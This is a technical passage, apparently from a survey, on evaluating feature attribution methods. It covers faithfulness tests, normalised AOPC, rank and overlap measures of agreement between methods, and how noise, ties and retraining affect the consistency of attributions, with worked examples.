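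| Method | Expected words kept | Original Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention (last layer) | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

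On the original test, random scores came second, because they kept four times as many words as most of the real methods did. On the corrected test, random scores came last, and attention and Value Zeroing moved from the bottom two places to the top two.

The correction raises each score to a power α before using it as a probability:

(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens and π is the share of the text that the test should keep. Software solves the equation for α numerically, separately for each method and input. To keep half the text with scores of (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1), α must be about 0.67, which gives probabilities of (0.86, 0.71, 0.21, 0.21). Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve. For Soft-NC, the same probabilities determine what to remove.

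The correction equalises the amount of text kept, but the result still depends on how the user scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. If we halve the scores to (0.4, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05), the power needed to keep half the text is about 0.37, and the probabilities are (0.71, 0.64, 0.33, 0.33). These are flatter than before, even though halving the scores didn't change their ratios.

Huang and Chan ran the corrected tests on five datasets with two models, Llama and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and included ReAGent as a further attribution method. No method was clearly best on Soft-NS. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on Soft-NC for both models and for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. However, they chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and dataset based on its results on these same tests, while they ran most of the other methods with default settings.

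The average also combines datasets with different score ranges. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Soft-NC ranged from 1.56 to 2.40 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but never exceeded 0.81 on the other four datasets. BoolQ therefore dominates the average, and without it Grad-ELLM would be fourth. Even with the correction, random scores had a higher average Soft-NC for this model than attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent. Huang and Chan report that most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half the text, and they don't know whether the cause is the methods or the model's need for context.

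### When the model sets the scale

Ordinary comprehensiveness uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't change it. But the range of values it can take depends on the model, which causes problems when researchers use it to compare how faithful attributions are for different models. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) found eleven studies at leading conferences that made such comparisons.

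The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average change in the output as the user removes the features one after another:

AOPC = (1/N) · Σ [f(x) − f(x without the first i features)]

The sum runs from i = 1 to N, the number of features. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when the user removes the highest-scoring feature first, and a high value is good. Sufficiency, as Edin and colleagues define it, is the AOPC when the user removes the lowest-scoring feature first, and a low value is good.

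Two linear models show the problem:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

If every feature equals 1, both outputs are 1, and the correct attributions are the coefficients. Removing the features of f₁ in the correct order produces cumulative drops in output of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For f₂ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both attributions are perfect, but f₂ scores higher because it relies mostly on one feature.

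Interactions between features change the range as well. If a model's answer requires both of two words, removing either one changes the output, but if either word is enough, the output stays the same until both are removed. In a pair of four-feature models that differ only in this respect, the highest possible AOPC is 0.925 when both features are necessary and 0.6 when one is enough.

Edin and colleagues correct for this by applying min-max scaling to the AOPC itself:

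NAOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The limits are the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal could produce for that model and input. Both linear models then score 1 for comprehensiveness. Min-max scaling is safer here than with attribution scores because its endpoints are the worst and best possible results, rather than the lowest and highest scores observed.

Finding the exact limits means trying all N! orders of the N features, which is practical only for very short texts. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about B · N² runs of the model. A beam width of five was enough for most of their datasets, and a 100-token text took about a minute with BERT on one data-centre chip. The AG-News dataset needed a beam width of 1,000,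 possibly because some of its features have an effect only in combination.

They tested eight attribution methods on twelve classifiers built from BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit of AOPC was around 0.8 for one BERT model and 0.3 for one RoBERTa model, so a score of 0.25 would be poor for the first and nearly perfect for the second. Normalising often changed which models ranked as more faithful. On AG-News, the correlation between the rankings of models by comprehensiveness before and after normalising was only 0.25 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order).

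Normalising changed the rankings of attribution methods within a model much less, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 across the five datasets of longer texts. The limits are the same for every method on a single model and input, so the ranking can change only when researchers average scores over inputs with different limits. Edin and colleagues therefore recommend normalising when comparing models or judging whether a single value is high, but consider it unnecessary for ranking methods on one model.

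Scores still differed widely between models after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method, DecompX, reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model but 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model fits the methods' assumptions less well, such as the assumption that features act independently, but they did not test this.

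## How is agreement between two methods measured?

Once two methods have scored the same features for the same target, a single number can summarise how similar their scores are. The choice of measure depends on what counts as disagreement. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 24 said that raw values from different methods aren't directly comparable. Instead, 21 looked at whether the methods picked the same top features, 19 at whether those features had the same sign, and 18 at whether they came in the same order. Sixteen also compared particular features, for example to see whether salary mattered more than credit score in a loan decision.

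Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Other researchers use ordinary correlation coefficients, or measures borrowed from research on search engines. To see how they differ, suppose two methods score the words of "A slow but deeply moving film" for a classifier's "positive" logit:

| Word | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| moving | 9 | 9 |
| but | 6 | −6 |
| slow | −5 | −4 |
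| deeply | 4 | 3 |
| film | 3 | 5 |
| a | 1 | −1 |

### Correlation coefficients

Pearson's correlation measures how close the two sets of scores come to lying on a straight line:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (bᵢ − b̄)² ]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two scores of feature i, and ā and b̄ are the two methods' average scores. If the scores are plotted against each other, r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. It is around 0 when the scores are unrelated. Multiplying all of one method's scores by a positive number doesn't change r. In the example, r is 73 / √(114 × 162), or 0.54.

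Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank and then applies the same formula. If there are no ties, this simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i and n is the number of features. Kendall's tau looks at pairs of features instead. It counts the pairs that both methods put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D):

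τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Both coefficients depend on whether the user ranks the scores from highest to lowest or by absolute value. In the example, ranking from highest to lowest gives a Spearman correlation of 0.37 and a Kendall's tau of 0.33, while ranking by absolute value gives 0.83 and 0.73. The word "but" accounts for most of the gap, because both methods give it the second-largest score by absolute value, with opposite signs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case in which two attributions have a Spearman correlation of 1.00 by absolute value and a Pearson correlation of −0.83. A reported rank correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state how they ranked the scores.

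Krishna and colleagues' six measures include Spearman's correlation over a set of features that the user chooses, and pairwise rank agreement, which is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. In the example, pairwise rank agreement is 13/15, or 0.87, when we rank by absolute value. Without ties, it equals (1 + τ)/2, so it is Kendall's tau on a different scale.

### Overlap among the top features

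The other four measures consider only the k features with the largest absolute scores. The simplest, feature agreement, is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. The rest add conditions. With k = 4, the first method's list is "moving", "but", "slow", "deeply", and the second's is "moving", "but", "film", "slow".

| Measure | A feature counts if it is in both lists and has | Example, k = 4 | Chance level | Chance level for n = 20, k = 5 |
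|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | (no further condition) | 0.75 | k/n | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | the same position | 0.50 | 1/n | 0.05 |
| Sign agreement | the same sign | 0.50 | k/2n | 0.125 |
| Signed rank agreement | the same position and sign | 0.25 | 1/2n | 0.025 |

The chance level is the average result for two random rankings, with random signs where signs matter. For feature agreement, each feature in the first list has a k/n probability of being in the second, so the chance level for a text of 20 words and lists of five is 0.25. Individual results vary a lot, and about 7% of random pairs share at least three of their top five.

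Some researchers divide the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list, which gives the Jaccard index. In the example it is 3/5, because the lists share three of their five distinct words.

### Rank-biased overlap

Feature agreement ignores the order within the top k and everything outside it. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) to compare search results, where the first few matter most and two search engines may return different documents. RBO calculates the overlap at every depth and gives greater depths less weight:

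RBO = (1 − p) · Σ pᵈ⁻¹ · A_d

A_d is the share of the top d features that the two lists have in common, and the sum runs over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The user chooses p between 0 and 1. The first position carries half the weight if p is 0.5, but a tenth if p is 0.9.

The original RBO formula is for lists of any length. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to a fixed list of n features by setting p to 1 − 1/n and adding the leftover weight, pⁿ, to the final depth. In the six-word example, ranked by absolute value, the overlaps at depths 1 to 6 are 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4, 1 and 1, so this version of RBO is 0.94.

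Random rankings also score high, so that value shows less agreement than it seems to. Two random rankings of n features have an expected overlap of d/n at depth d, which gives an average RBO of 1 − pⁿ. This is 0.67 for six features and approaches 0.63 for long lists. Hwang and colleagues compare their results with simulated rankings, made by randomly disturbing one shared order. They study how much SHAP scores vary between runs. This variation also limits how far SHAP can agree with any other method.

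### Correcting for chance

*Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (Han and Kim, 2026) warns that people sometimes treat 0.5 as a natural midpoint for agreement scores. In the DNA models it studies, a researcher might compare the top 20 of 512 positions scored by each method. Two random methods would have a Jaccard index of 0.02, so 0.3 would be a strong result. With only 30 positions, the same 0.3 would be worse than chance.

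Han and Kim's correction, which has the same form as older ones in statistics, works for any measure whose maximum is 1:

corrected score = (s − π) / (1 − π)

Here s is the observed score and π is the chance level. The corrected score is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance and negative below chance. Applying this correction to feature agreement gives Kuncheva's index, which *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists among the most widely accepted measures for comparing top-k lists. If two methods share three of their top five features out of 20, their agreement is 0.6 before correction and 0.47 after it. In the six-word example, the score falls from 0.75 to 0.25 because chance alone would give 0.67.

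The correction affects how we read Krishna and colleagues' results. On a dataset with seven features, they set k to 5, so random rankings would have a feature agreement of 0.71. They report that methods agreed somewhat more on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures. But these two measures have the highest chance levels, 0.71 and 0.5, so we may learn little about the methods from the difference. They also found lower rank agreement on a dataset with 20 features than on the one with seven, and suggested the number of features as a possible reason. The chance level of rank agreement is also lower with 20 features, at 0.05 compared with 0.14 for seven.

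Random rankings can also be too easy to beat. Han and Kim calculated how often an uninformative method would find the site where a protein binds to DNA. The chance level was 0.039 if the site could be anywhere, but 0.070 once they allowed for sites being concentrated near the middle of the window. Text may have similar patterns. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) found that the methods that agreed most with others favoured similar parts of speech. If two methods tend to give nouns high scores, they will agree more than random rankings do, even on a model that doesn't rely on nouns. A stricter comparison would shuffle scores only among words with the same part of speech.

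### When most features score zero

Sparse-autoencoder latents cause a different problem, because most of them are inactive on any one input. Suppose two methods score 1,000 latents. Both give positive scores to the same 20 active latents, but in exactly reversed order, and both give the other 980 a score of zero.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Spearman, all 1,000 latents | 0.9997 |
| Kendall's tau-b, all 1,000 | 0.98 |
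| Pearson, all 1,000, if active scores are 1 to 20 | 0.53 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Kendall's tau-a, all 1,000 | 0.04 |
| Feature agreement, k = 20 | 1 |
| Rank agreement, k = 20 | 0 |
| Spearman, Kendall or Pearson, active 20 only | −1 |

The Spearman correlation is so high because tied features share their average rank. The inactive latents all get rank 510.5, while the active ones have ranks from 1 to 20. This gap is much larger than the differences among the active ranks, so reversing the order of the active latents barely changes the correlation. The 0.9997 shows only that both methods gave nonzero scores to the same latents. If both methods use an all-zero baseline, inactive latents score zero automatically, so most of this agreement comes from the autoencoder.

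Kendall's tau is 0.04 or 0.98 in the example, depending on how the user treats ties. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) describes the two versions. Tau-a is the average result over all the ways of breaking ties at random, while tau-b adjusts for the information lost to ties. Of the 499,500 pairs of latents, 19,600 contain one active and one inactive latent, and the two methods order all of these the same way. They order the 190 pairs of active latents in opposite ways, and the remaining 479,710 pairs are tied. Subtracting the 190 reversed pairs from the 19,600 matching pairs leaves 19,410. Tau-a divides this by the total number of pairs to get 0.04, and tau-b divides it by the 19,790 untied pairs to get 0.98.

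A third option, breaking ties by the latents' position in the list, would raise tau to 0.999, because it puts the inactive latents in the same arbitrary order for both methods. Corsi and Urbano found the same kind of inflation in RBO when ties between search results are broken by document number. LIME explanations with a limit on the number of words also contain many zeros, so one must also choose how to treat ties for text.

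The most informative approach is to calculate the correlation only over features that at least one method gives a nonzero score, and to report how many features this leaves out. Using only features to which both methods give nonzero scores would hide cases where one method gives a feature a large score and the other gives it zero.

### When many scores are close to zero

Rank correlation can also make agreement look too low. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives the example "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method gives the first six words scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.06, and gives "great" 1.00. The other reverses those six scores and gives "great" 0.80. Both methods score "great" far above the other words, but Kendall's tau is −0.43 because 15 of the 21 pairs are among the six unimportant words. Pearson's correlation is 0.99.

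Jukić and colleagues therefore recommend Pearson's correlation. They found it was consistently higher than Kendall's tau on real classifiers, and took this as a sign that small differences between unimportant words were lowering tau. For example, on film reviews classified by DistilBERT, a small language model, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 and a tau of 0.29. But tau is usually lower than Pearson's correlation for the same strength of relationship. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of 0.55 would correspond to a tau of about 0.37, so unimportant words can explain only part of the gap.

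Pearson's correlation has its own weakness, because a single word can determine the result. In the same example, it falls from 0.99 to −1 when the scores for "great" are left out. If both methods gave a very high score to a start marker, the correlation could be high even if they disagreed completely about the rest of the text. To train models for which different attribution methods agree, Schwarzschild and colleagues combined Pearson's and Spearman's correlations, because each can miss agreement that the other detects.

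Jain and Wallace (2019) had already noticed the problem with Kendall's tau in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores, and acknowledged that irrelevant words might have lowered the correlations. They argued that this couldn't be the whole explanation, because the same noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out. This argument depends on irrelevant words adding about as much noise for every method. They also considered comparing only the top k words, but thought it would be hard to choose k and to correlate two lists that contain different words.

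One way to handle the second difficulty is to keep every feature but give all those outside a method's top k the same rank. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) does this for database columns. The shared rank is (n + k + 1)/2, the average of the remaining positions, and the distance between two methods is the sum of the absolute differences in rank. With k = 1, the two methods in the "Rashomon" example would agree perfectly. But with k = 20, the two rankings of the 1,000 latents would still look almost identical, because reversing the top 20 gives a distance of 200, while two top-20 lists with no features in common would have a distance of 20,000.

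### How to choose k

A larger k makes it easier for two methods to share features, and once k equals n, feature agreement is always 1. But Krishna and colleagues found that rank agreement fell as k increased. For news texts, they chose k = 11, a quarter of the average text length. The data scientists they interviewed typically looked at the top five to ten features.

A fixed k does not depend on how a method distributes its scores. If a text has two words with high scores and 18 near zero, a top five includes three words that score near zero. If seven words have nearly equal scores, it leaves out two that score almost as high as the five it includes. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, note that some researchers instead select every token that scores above a threshold such as 0.1, but scores tend to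 be smaller in longer sentences.

Kamp and colleagues set k separately for each input and method by counting peaks in the scores. A token is a peak if it scores higher than both its neighbours and higher than the average for the text. For example, if six tokens score 0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.25. The second and fifth tokens are peaks, so k is 2. The third token scores higher than the fifth but isn't selected, because it is next to a higher-scoring token and may belong to the same phrase. The procedure therefore changes which tokens are selected, as well as how many.

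The test used a DistilBERT model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The inputs averaged 21 tokens, and human annotators had highlighted about four important tokens in each. The six attribution methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, and the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, each with and without multiplication by the input. The average number of peaks ranged from 4.5 for SHAP to 7.3 for Integrated Gradients.

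Kamp and colleagues measured agreement by calculating the share of methods that selected each token, then averaging this over all the tokens that at least one method selected. The table shows how much the agreement scores, summed over comparisons between methods, increased when the researchers replaced a fixed k with peaks.

| Fixed k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
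| Integrated Gradients | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

The procedure did not improve on a fixed k above 5, and its gains over k = 4, the number human annotators chose on average, are small. Its main benefit is finding a reasonable k without human annotations. Its measure of agreement also needs careful interpretation, because it can't fall below 0.5 for two methods. Even if they select completely different tokens, half of the methods selected each token.

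Using peaks doesn't remove every mismatch between neighbouring words. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* found that one method consistently selected the determiner (such as "the") in a noun phrase, where others selected the noun. Agreement was higher when the comparison treated each phrase as one unit. Agreement about phrases may be enough for someone who only wants to know which part of a sentence mattered.

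### Three kinds of agreement about training documents

Attribution methods can also score the documents a model was trained on, to estimate how much each one contributed to an output. The documents then replace tokens as the features, and the same measures apply. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 such methods from four families in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. Four use gradients of the model's error, three use the model's internal states, two use text embeddings from separate models, and three use word overlap. The researchers fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets, and compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 combinations of model and dataset.

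Each method turns a document into a vector, and most then score a training document by the dot product of its vector with that of the test example. This allowed Schoenegger and Roth to measure agreement at three points. They first compared the vectors with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high if documents that are close together under one method are also close together under the other:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

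The rows of X and Y are the two methods' vectors for the same documents, after subtracting the average vector, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Next, they compared the full rankings of the documents with Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau and RBO. Finally, they tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents the other method would score higher. For each test example, they drew 2,000 random pairs, fitted a logistic regression to 80% of them and measured its accuracy on the rest, where guessing would give 0.5.

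Methods from the same family generally had similar vectors, but their rankings agreed only moderately. Accuracy in predicting pairs was consistently above 0.75 only within families. Across families, it exceeded 0.65 only between word-overlap and embedding methods. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that anyone replacing a method to save compute should choose another from the same family.

The three measures often gave different results. One gradient method, which adjusts its scores using the curvature of the model's error, had high CKA and high prediction accuracy with the other gradient methods, but almost no rank correlation with them. BM25 (a word-overlap method) and a method based on attention patterns had fairly high CKA but weak rank correlation and low prediction accuracy. When Schoenegger and Roth used each measure to group the 12 methods into clusters, the clusters from different kinds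 of measure had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.30. The figures for prediction are difficult to interpret, though, because the correlation between the prediction-based clusters across models and datasets is just 0.16 in one table but 0.79 in the main results.

The design of the prediction test appears to explain how prediction accuracy can be high when rank correlation is almost zero, even though both depend on the order of pairs. The regression has a single weight and no constant term, so it can only keep the first method's order or reverse it. Apart from ties and small effects of rescaling, its accuracy for each test example is therefore (1 + |τ|)/2. If τ is 0.6 for one test example and −0.6 for another, the average τ is 0, but the accuracy is 0.8 for both. Schoenegger and Roth instead suggest that two methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing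 on the full ranking.

High accuracy and an average correlation near zero can then occur together only if the methods rank documents in similar orders for some test examples and in opposite orders for others. In that case, anyone who replaced one method with another that needs less compute would still need some of the original method's scores for each test example, to find out whether to reverse the new method's ranking.

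## How consistent is one method with itself?

Two runs of LIME on the same sentence can rank the words differently, because each run deletes different random sets of words. As with SHAP, this variation limits how closely LIME can agree with any other method. Two methods may therefore correlate weakly because of noise in each, even if they measure the same thing. To check for this noise, researchers measure consistency, which is how similar one method's scores are across runs that differ only in ways that should not matter.

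In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) distinguish between rerunning a method on one model and applying it to several models trained on the same data. The input can also change, and so can the answer that a text-generating model happens to give.

| What changes | Should the scores stay the same? |
|---|---|
| The method's random seed | Yes |
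| The input, slightly or by rewording | Only if the model processes both versions in the same way |
| The model, by retraining or added noise | Only if the new model depends on the same features |
| The model's own answer to the same prompt | Yes if the target is an average over answers, no if it is one particular answer |

Of the four changes, only a change of seed should always leave the scores the same. The other three can change what the output depends on, so different scores may be correct.

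### Repeating a sampling method

If the model is deterministic, the plain gradient and leave-one-out give the same scores on every run, apart from rounding, but the scores from methods that use random samples vary between runs. Müller and colleagues trained 20 classifiers of news texts and ran several sampling methods ten times on each text. For LIME, the average Euclidean distance between the ten sets of scores fell from 0.047 with 25 samples to 0.012 with 300.

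KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, was much less consistent. Its average distance was over 60,000 with 25 samples and over six million with 100, but only 0.95 with 300. The regression has one unknown score per word and the texts averaged 43 words, so a small sample was probably not enough to determine the scores. Similarly, on tabular data, 25 samples gave enormous distances for datasets with 30 and 34 features, but not for one with 16. Captum, the software library Müller and colleagues used, takes 25 samples by default.

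The number of samples needed also varied between models with the same architecture and training data. Some settings had to be up to twelve times higher for one model than for another, so a user has to check each model separately.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) propose a way to measure how much of a ranking is stable despite this noise. They run a method 50 times on one input, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and calculate the distance between the distributions of each pair of features. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number for which the distributions of every pair among the top k features are at least a chosen distance apart.

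For example, suppose three features have average scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.29, and each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the scores follow normal distributions, the distance between the first two features is almost 1, while the distance between the second and third is only 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, k is 2, because the definition only compares features within the top k and doesn't compare them with the next one down. But the second feature will often swap places with the third, so only the first place is stable.

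Conti and colleagues tested the measure on four tabular datasets. With a random forest as the model, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for 74% to 100% of inputs, depending on the dataset. They also showed with artificial data that k falls when more features share the same range of scores. Rankings for long texts may therefore have few secure places.

### Thresholds for repeated runs

A ranking can be almost perfectly repeatable while the scores behind it are wrong. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, found this when they used Expected Gradients to attribute a classifier's uncertainty about its answer to the tokens of a question. Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over random baselines and random points on the path. They repeated the calculation with different seeds and numbers of samples, and set thresholds in advance for how similar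 the results had to be. The table gives medians over four artificial questions for each of three kinds of baseline.

| Check | Required | Training prompts | Matching prompt without the key clue | All-zero embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation of token rankings | at least 0.95 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Gap between the scores' sum and the change in output | at most 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.014 | 0.643 |
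| Relative difference between sets of scores | at most 0.10 | 0.156 | 0.038 | 0.338 |

All three baselines passed the ranking check and failed the completeness check. The failure was severe for the all-zero baseline, given that the uncertainty measure only ranges from 0 to 1. Ordinary Integrated Gradients with more points on the path nearly closed the completeness gap for the matching prompts. The ranking check alone would not have shown that this extra computation was needed.

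Achara and colleagues used a separate set of thresholds for medical questions given to a Llama-2-7B classifier. For example, repeated runs had to share at least 75% of their top 20 tokens on average. A run with 1,024 baseline prompts failed these ranking checks, but the average of three such runs, each with different prompts, passed. Part of the check compared this average with averages of only two of the three runs, which would agree with it to some extent even if the runs were noisy. Achara and colleagues describe their thresholds as operational choices, which don't guarantee that an attribution is good.

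### How noise limits agreement

Suppose each observed score is a true score, the one the method would give with unlimited samples, plus a random error. If the errors of two methods are independent of each other and of the true scores, they don't change the covariance between the methods on average. But they do increase the variance of each method's scores, and the correlation formula divides by the square root of those variances. Yang and Rouder (2026), in *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology*, derive the result for psychological tests, where the same problem occurs:

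observed r ≈ true r · σ₁σ₂ / √[(σ₁² + τ₁²)(σ₂² + τ₂²)]

Here σ² is the variance of a method's true scores across features and τ² is the variance of its errors. The ratio σ²/(σ² + τ²) is the method's reliability, R, so the formula becomes

observed r ≈ true r · √(R₁ · R₂)

We can estimate a method's reliability, R, by correlating two independent runs of it, since their true scores are identical. If two methods have reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81, their expected correlation is only √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72 even when their true scores are identical. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then suggest a true correlation of about 0.60 / 0.72 = 0.83.

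In Yang and Rouder's simulation of 200 people taking two tests, noise reduced a true correlation of 0.7 to 0.41. Adding more people wouldn't have helped, because their scores would have been just as noisy. Similarly, in attribution, averaging over more texts doesn't remove the cap, but averaging over more runs per text raises it. In the example, averaging four runs of each method would raise the reliabilities to about 0.88 and 0.94, and the cap to 0.91.

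For Pearson's correlation, the formula is exact under these assumptions, although a correlation calculated from a few words can be higher or lower by chance. The formula can fail if the errors are related, for example because both methods use the same random set of altered texts. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* adds a separate term for shared errors, which can raise or lower the covariance.

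For Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau, the formula is only approximate. Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler (2018), in *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations*, show that the bias from small errors depends on how the differences between true scores are distributed near zero. A small error can swap two features only if their scores are close, so rank correlation may fall more than the formula predicts for texts with many words of nearly equal importance.

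The reliabilities should come from runs on the same model and input. Retraining may change what the model depends on, and two methods applied to the new model could both detect the change. Counting that change as error would make the cap too low.

### Small changes to the input

Relative input stability (RIS) and relative output stability (ROS) measure how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, define them as

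RIS = max ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε)

ROS = max ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε)

Here e and e′ are the scores for the original input x and an altered input x′, and h gives the model's logits. The formulas divide by e and x feature by feature, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The first maximum in each formula runs over many slightly altered inputs that keep the same predicted class. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability.

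Suppose one of two scores rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the other stays the same, so the relative change is 0.2. If the relative change in the input was 0.01, RIS is 20. ROS is 2 if the logits changed by 0.1 and 0.05 if they changed by 4. ROS therefore penalises a change in scores less when the model's output changed too. Agarwal and colleagues argue that scores should vary where the model behaves differently. Their third measure divides by the relative change in the model's internal representation, because a model can compute the same answer in a different way.

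All three measures have a weakness with text. A rise from 0.001 to 0.003 is a relative change of 2, ten times that of a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, so words that hardly matter can dominate the result. To compare a text with a reworded version, users must first match the words, as they do for translations. A paraphrase that means the same to a reader may change the model's answer, and then the scores should change too.

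In tests on three tabular datasets, SmoothGrad was the most stable method on ROS and the representation-based measure. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, and two nearly identical inputs have nearly identical sets of noisy copies. Its stability may therefore come from the averaging, and is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that returned the same scores for every input would have a perfect RIS and ROS of 0 but would be useless. Training explanations to be stable also risks making them more stable without making them more faithful.

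### Retrained and altered models

Two models can give nearly the same answers for different reasons. Müller and colleagues compared 20 news classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The classifiers averaged 91% accuracy and their output probabilities were almost indistinguishable, yet the same attribution method often gave very different scores for two of the models. Scores computed for one model may therefore be wrong for its replacement.

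When two features are strongly correlated, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in loan applications, a model can rely mainly on either one, so retraining may reverse which is more important. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that if one model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt ratio, no ranking can match what each model relies on, stay the same for all the models, and have no ties. A ranking without ties must put one of the two features first, so using the same ranking for both models makes it wrong for one of them.

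The four-line proof follows almost directly from the definitions. How much the result matters depends on how often retraining reverses the order of two features. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public tabular datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models. But correlation alone doesn't make a pair unstable. On a set of Lending Club loans, one feature in each correlated pair was clearly more important, so no correlated pair was unstable.

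If SHAP scores change when a model is retrained, one solution is to average them over many retrained models and accept ties between features that the average can't separate. This suits someone who wants to know what models of this kind generally rely on, but someone investigating why one deployed model made a mistake needs that model's own scores, even if retraining would change them.

Caraker and colleagues also ran a small test on DistilBERT. They scored each token by the average attention it received and checked whether neighbouring tokens swapped places in the ranking between versions of the model. Ten versions had random noise added to their attention weights, and the others were fine-tuned on film reviews with five different seeds.

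| How the versions differed | Mean Spearman correlation | Neighbouring pairs that swapped more than 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.637 | 88% |
| Fine-tuning, one pass through the data | 0.956 | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuning, three passes | 0.965 | 14.5% |

The noise was about 20 times larger than the changes made by fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning figures are a better guide to what happens when developers retrain a model. Even then, "not" and "bad" changed order 40% of the time in one sentence, so a user checking whether the model handled the negation would get an answer that depends on the seed.

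Caraker and colleagues call these results preliminary evidence and "not a formal extension" of the theorem to language models, because attention weights aren't SHAP values and groups of correlated columns don't correspond neatly to token positions. But elsewhere they write that token-level explanations face the same impossibility, which is a stronger claim than this test can support.

### When the model's answers vary

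Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) study how this affects Shapley values. They gave GPT-4.1-mini lists of symptoms and asked for the likely disease. To score each symptom, they removed symptoms in different combinations and measured how similar each new answer was to the answer for the full list.

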